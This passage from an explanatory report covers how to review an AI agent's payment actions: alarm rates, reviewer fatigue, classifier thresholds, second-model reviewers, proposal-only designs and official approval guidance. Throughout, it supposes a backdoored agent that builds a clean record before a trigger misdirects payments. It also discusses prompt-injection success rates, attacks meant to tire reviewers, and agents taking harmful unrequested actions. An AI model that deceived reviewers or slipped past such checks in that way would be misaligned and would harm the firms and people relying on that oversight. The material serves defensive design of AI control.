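The time staff spend on reviews depends on how many actions the company takes. At 10 payments a day and 250 working days a year, the manufacturer would take four years to make 10,000 payments. The 209 alarms over that period would average about one a week and, at ten minutes each, take 35 hours in total to review. A company with 10,000 such actions a day would need 35 hours of review every day, which is work for about five people.

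These averages assume that bad actions arrive at a steady rate. A backdoored agent might behave well for months and then misdirect every payment after a certain date. Several alarms in one day are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the same number spread over a month. With 10 payments a day and a 2% false alarm rate, three or more false alarms on one day should happen by chance only about once in four or five years, if false alarms are independent. The manufacturer could reasonably suspend all payments whenever this happens. The 90% detection rate is also an average over different faults. If all 10 bad payments have the same cause and the checks can't detect it, the checks will miss all 10.

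### How well people review

Someone has to recognise the nine real alarms among the 209. The best recent evidence on whether people can do this comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer of the 209 alarms would approve 95.7% of them. A more informative test is to give reviewers a request they should refuse.

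Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission to run them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

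Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. A clerk who sees one held payment a week, with an employer's money at stake, may do much better. But a clerk who did no better than the testers would stop only about one of the 10 bad payments, even though the checks had flagged nine. Refusing automatically is therefore safer when the evidence is clear, such as when an account number doesn't match.

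Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and a model graded the sessions.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The manufacturer should prevent whoever answers the alarms from changing the equivalent setting.

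### Asking better questions

People may review more carefully when they have more to review at once. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from users rejecting harmless plans that weren't what they wanted, so the difference doesn't show that people notice danger more often in a plan.

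In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For complex decisions, it suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan, and for high-risk ones, requiring a written reason. It also recommends that reviewers know the subject and the agent's usual mistakes. These ideas are sensible, but IMDA gives no measurements of how much they improve detection.

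An approval request for a payment can be designed so that the clerk has to check the account before approving. Suppose the screen shows that the supplier's account changed six days ago, gives the phone number the firm had before the change, and has a box for the last four digits of the account number. If the screen doesn't show that number, the clerk has to phone the supplier to fill in the box. This takes longer than clicking a button, but is feasible with one alarm a week.

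As with the downstream check, the firm's software should supply the wording, not the agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. IMDA suggests including a confidence score, but a score from a backdoored agent could make a bad payment look safer.

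### Choosing a threshold

A stricter check catches more bad actions and raises more false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *r* the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad one, *h* the harm it would do and *c* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if

p × r × h > c

Suppose a review costs €10, a bad payment loses €48,000 and the reviewer recognises half of the bad payments. For a flagged payment, *p* is 4.3%, so a review prevents about €1,030 of expected loss. For an unflagged one, *p* is about 1 in 9,800, and a review prevents about €2.45, which is less than it costs. Reviewing a flagged payment of €180 isn't worthwhile either, because it would prevent only about €4 of loss.

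Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates how much a threshold matters. Its classifier has a fast filter that errs towards blocking and a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter blocks. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but its miss rate rose to the 17% that Tu and Tu cite. The miss rates come from just 52 actions, so they differ by only about five actions.

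Applied to the manufacturer's 10,000 actions, these rates would give:

| | Alarms | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 858 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 48 | 1.7 |

The strict setting would cost about €8,100 more in reviews and flag roughly one more bad payment, worth €48,000. It would save money only if reviewers recognise more than about 16% of bad payments. If they recognise only 13.6%, as the testers did, it would lose money, and the extra alarms might make them worse at spotting bad payments. The manufacturer therefore needs to measure what share of bad payments its reviewers recognise before it makes the check stricter.

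### When a second opinion helps

A second model can examine some alarms at a lower cost than a person. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a feature of its coding agent Codex, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, while the main agent's permissions stay the same. OpenAI prefers this to having the main agent judge its own requests, because training optimises that agent to finish the task and so pushes it to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The purchasing agent's permissions should also stay the same during review, so that a mistaken reviewer can't release a payment that the grant forbids.

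In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs measured the effect by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of this improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect.

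The reviewer's performance also depends on what information it receives. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence it, and hostile text in tool results can't reach it directly. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic gave it this material as well. Without it, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier, such as a job number, or invented it. This is the main question for a payment, so the manufacturer should give the reviewer the supplier record and the purchase order directly.

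A second reviewer helps less if they miss the same cases as the first. If each misses 10% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if the second misses half of the payments that the first missed, 5% get past both. Anthropic's study shows such an overlap between human testers and a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of these, when they would have caught about 16 if the mistakes had been unrelated.

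Which model makes a good reviewer depends on the suspected fault:

- A fresh copy of the same model may catch a mistake that came from a long or confusing context, but it would respond to the same triggers.
- A different model probably lacks the agent's backdoor, unless both developers trained on the same poisoned data. It may still believe the same lie, since emails that deceived one model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests usually deceived others too.
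- An earlier version that the firm has tested is a good comparison if retraining has changed the agent. It shares any backdoor that was there from the start, and a false note in the agent's memory would mislead it too.

Each additional reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 2% of good payments, with little overlap, and either can stop a payment, nearly 4% of good payments are stopped. For a plain fact such as an account number, a database lookup is a better second check than a model. Models are more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether a few late deliveries justify a lower rating.

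### Proposing without executing

The source check would need to cover less if the agent never supplied the payment details. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a design of this kind for answering questions about company data, based on a system Wu led at Apple. A language model works out what a user wants to know and phrases the reply. Between these steps, fixed software matches the question to one of a few thousand templates, asks the user to confirm it, and runs the matching database query. If no template fits, the system declines to answer. The model can therefore influence which question the system answers, but not the figure it returns.

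Wu extends this rule to agents by letting a component that can fabricate influence which action it proposes, but never which action the system executes. The purchasing agent would output only "pay invoice 7731". Ordinary software would look up the supplier, the amount and the approved account, and build the transfer from them. A backdoor couldn't insert a stranger's account number, because the software would have no input field for one. The same invoice number would always produce the same transfer, whatever else the agent had written.

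A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, works in a similar way, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may pay out. The agent receives reference codes in place of names, salaries and bank details, and protected hardware checks every action against the credential. IMDA's description comes from the company and includes no test results.

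Wu calls the extension to actions a hypothesis and has not built such a system. He also identifies two weaknesses in the original design. Users may confirm a question without reading it properly, and a badly written template gives wrong answers without warning. For example, if the payment software looked up accounts by supplier name and two suppliers had the same name, it could pay the wrong one every time. The agent also still chooses which invoices to propose, so it can cause harm within its permitted scope.

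Like fixed task grants, the design suits work that repeats a few kinds of request, which Wu gives as one of its conditions.

### Official recommendations

Three official documents from 2026 call for human approval of the riskiest actions, but differ in what they count as risky. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as a system reset, an outgoing network connection or the deletion of important records. They suggest requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. But agreement between agents that run the same model is weak evidence that an action is safe, because one backdoor could affect them all.

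IMDA names four kinds of action that should require approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or incurring legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that a user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

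The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends basing approval on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An agent should pause before an important action and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision.

The documents agree that people should decide what counts as high-stakes. The Five Eyes agencies assign this decision to the system's designers or operators and rule out leaving it to the agent. In the Singapore Consensus, developers build the means to pause an agent, and the organisations that deploy it decide when to use them. None of the three documents sets an amount above which a payment needs approval. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, but elsewhere describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

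Read strictly, the guidance would require a person to approve the matching €48,000 payment that the decision table only schedules. The threshold calculation suggests that reviewing each such payment separately isn't worth the cost. Batch review, which the Singapore Consensus also accepts, would be a reasonable compromise. A clerk could look through the scheduled transfers once a day and cancel any that seem wrong.

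Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as an example, scores each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and also whether a person can realistically review the action. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. If reviewers cannot tell whether an action is bad, it is more honest to keep the agent from taking it than to require their approval.

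The Singapore Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record is evidence that ordinary mistakes are rare, but an agent with a backdoor can build up a perfect record until its trigger appears. After a good record, the manufacturer could stop reviewing €180 payments, because the worst outcome is small. It should keep the strict checks on new bank details however long the agent has behaved well.

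### Owners, records and time limits

Each kind of high-stakes action needs an owner, such as the head of finance for payments or the head of purchasing for supplier ratings. The owner decides which outcome applies in each case, names the people who answer alarms and takes responsibility for mistakes. The agent must not be able to edit the list of high-stakes actions or the rule.

Besides the usual log entry for the call, the software should record the results of both checks, the versions of the model and the rule, who decided, and how long they took. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because few refusals or very fast answers may mean that reviewers aren't reading the requests. Few refusals may also mean that nearly all the alarms are false. To distinguish the two, the manufacturer can plant fake bad payments that the software would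 never send. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%, an imprecise estimate but enough to reveal a serious problem.

An approval should expire quickly and cover only the call the reviewer saw. Otherwise, a clerk could approve a payment at noon and the software could send it at five, after someone had changed the supplier record. The software should therefore compare the account with the record again just before it sends the money.

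If nobody answers, IMDA advises denying the action by default. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if nobody is available. Holding a payment overnight does the manufacturer little harm if its invoices allow 30 days. A longer delay might stop a delivery that the factory needs, so the owner should name a deputy. Releasing held payments automatically after a few days would be dangerous, because an attacker could send a false invoice just before a holiday.

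Finally, the manufacturer has to test the whole sequence again whenever it changes a model, including the one that gives second opinions. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes require a review, since a change to one agent can affect others that work with it. The manufacturer could replay 500 good payments from the past year and 50 altered ones, with transfers switched off. If the false-flag rate is still 2%, the checks should flag about 10 of the good payments. If they catch all 50 altered payments, they probably miss fewer than 6% of payments altered in similar ways. Some of the altered payments should include possible triggers, such as future dates or details that would only appear in live work.
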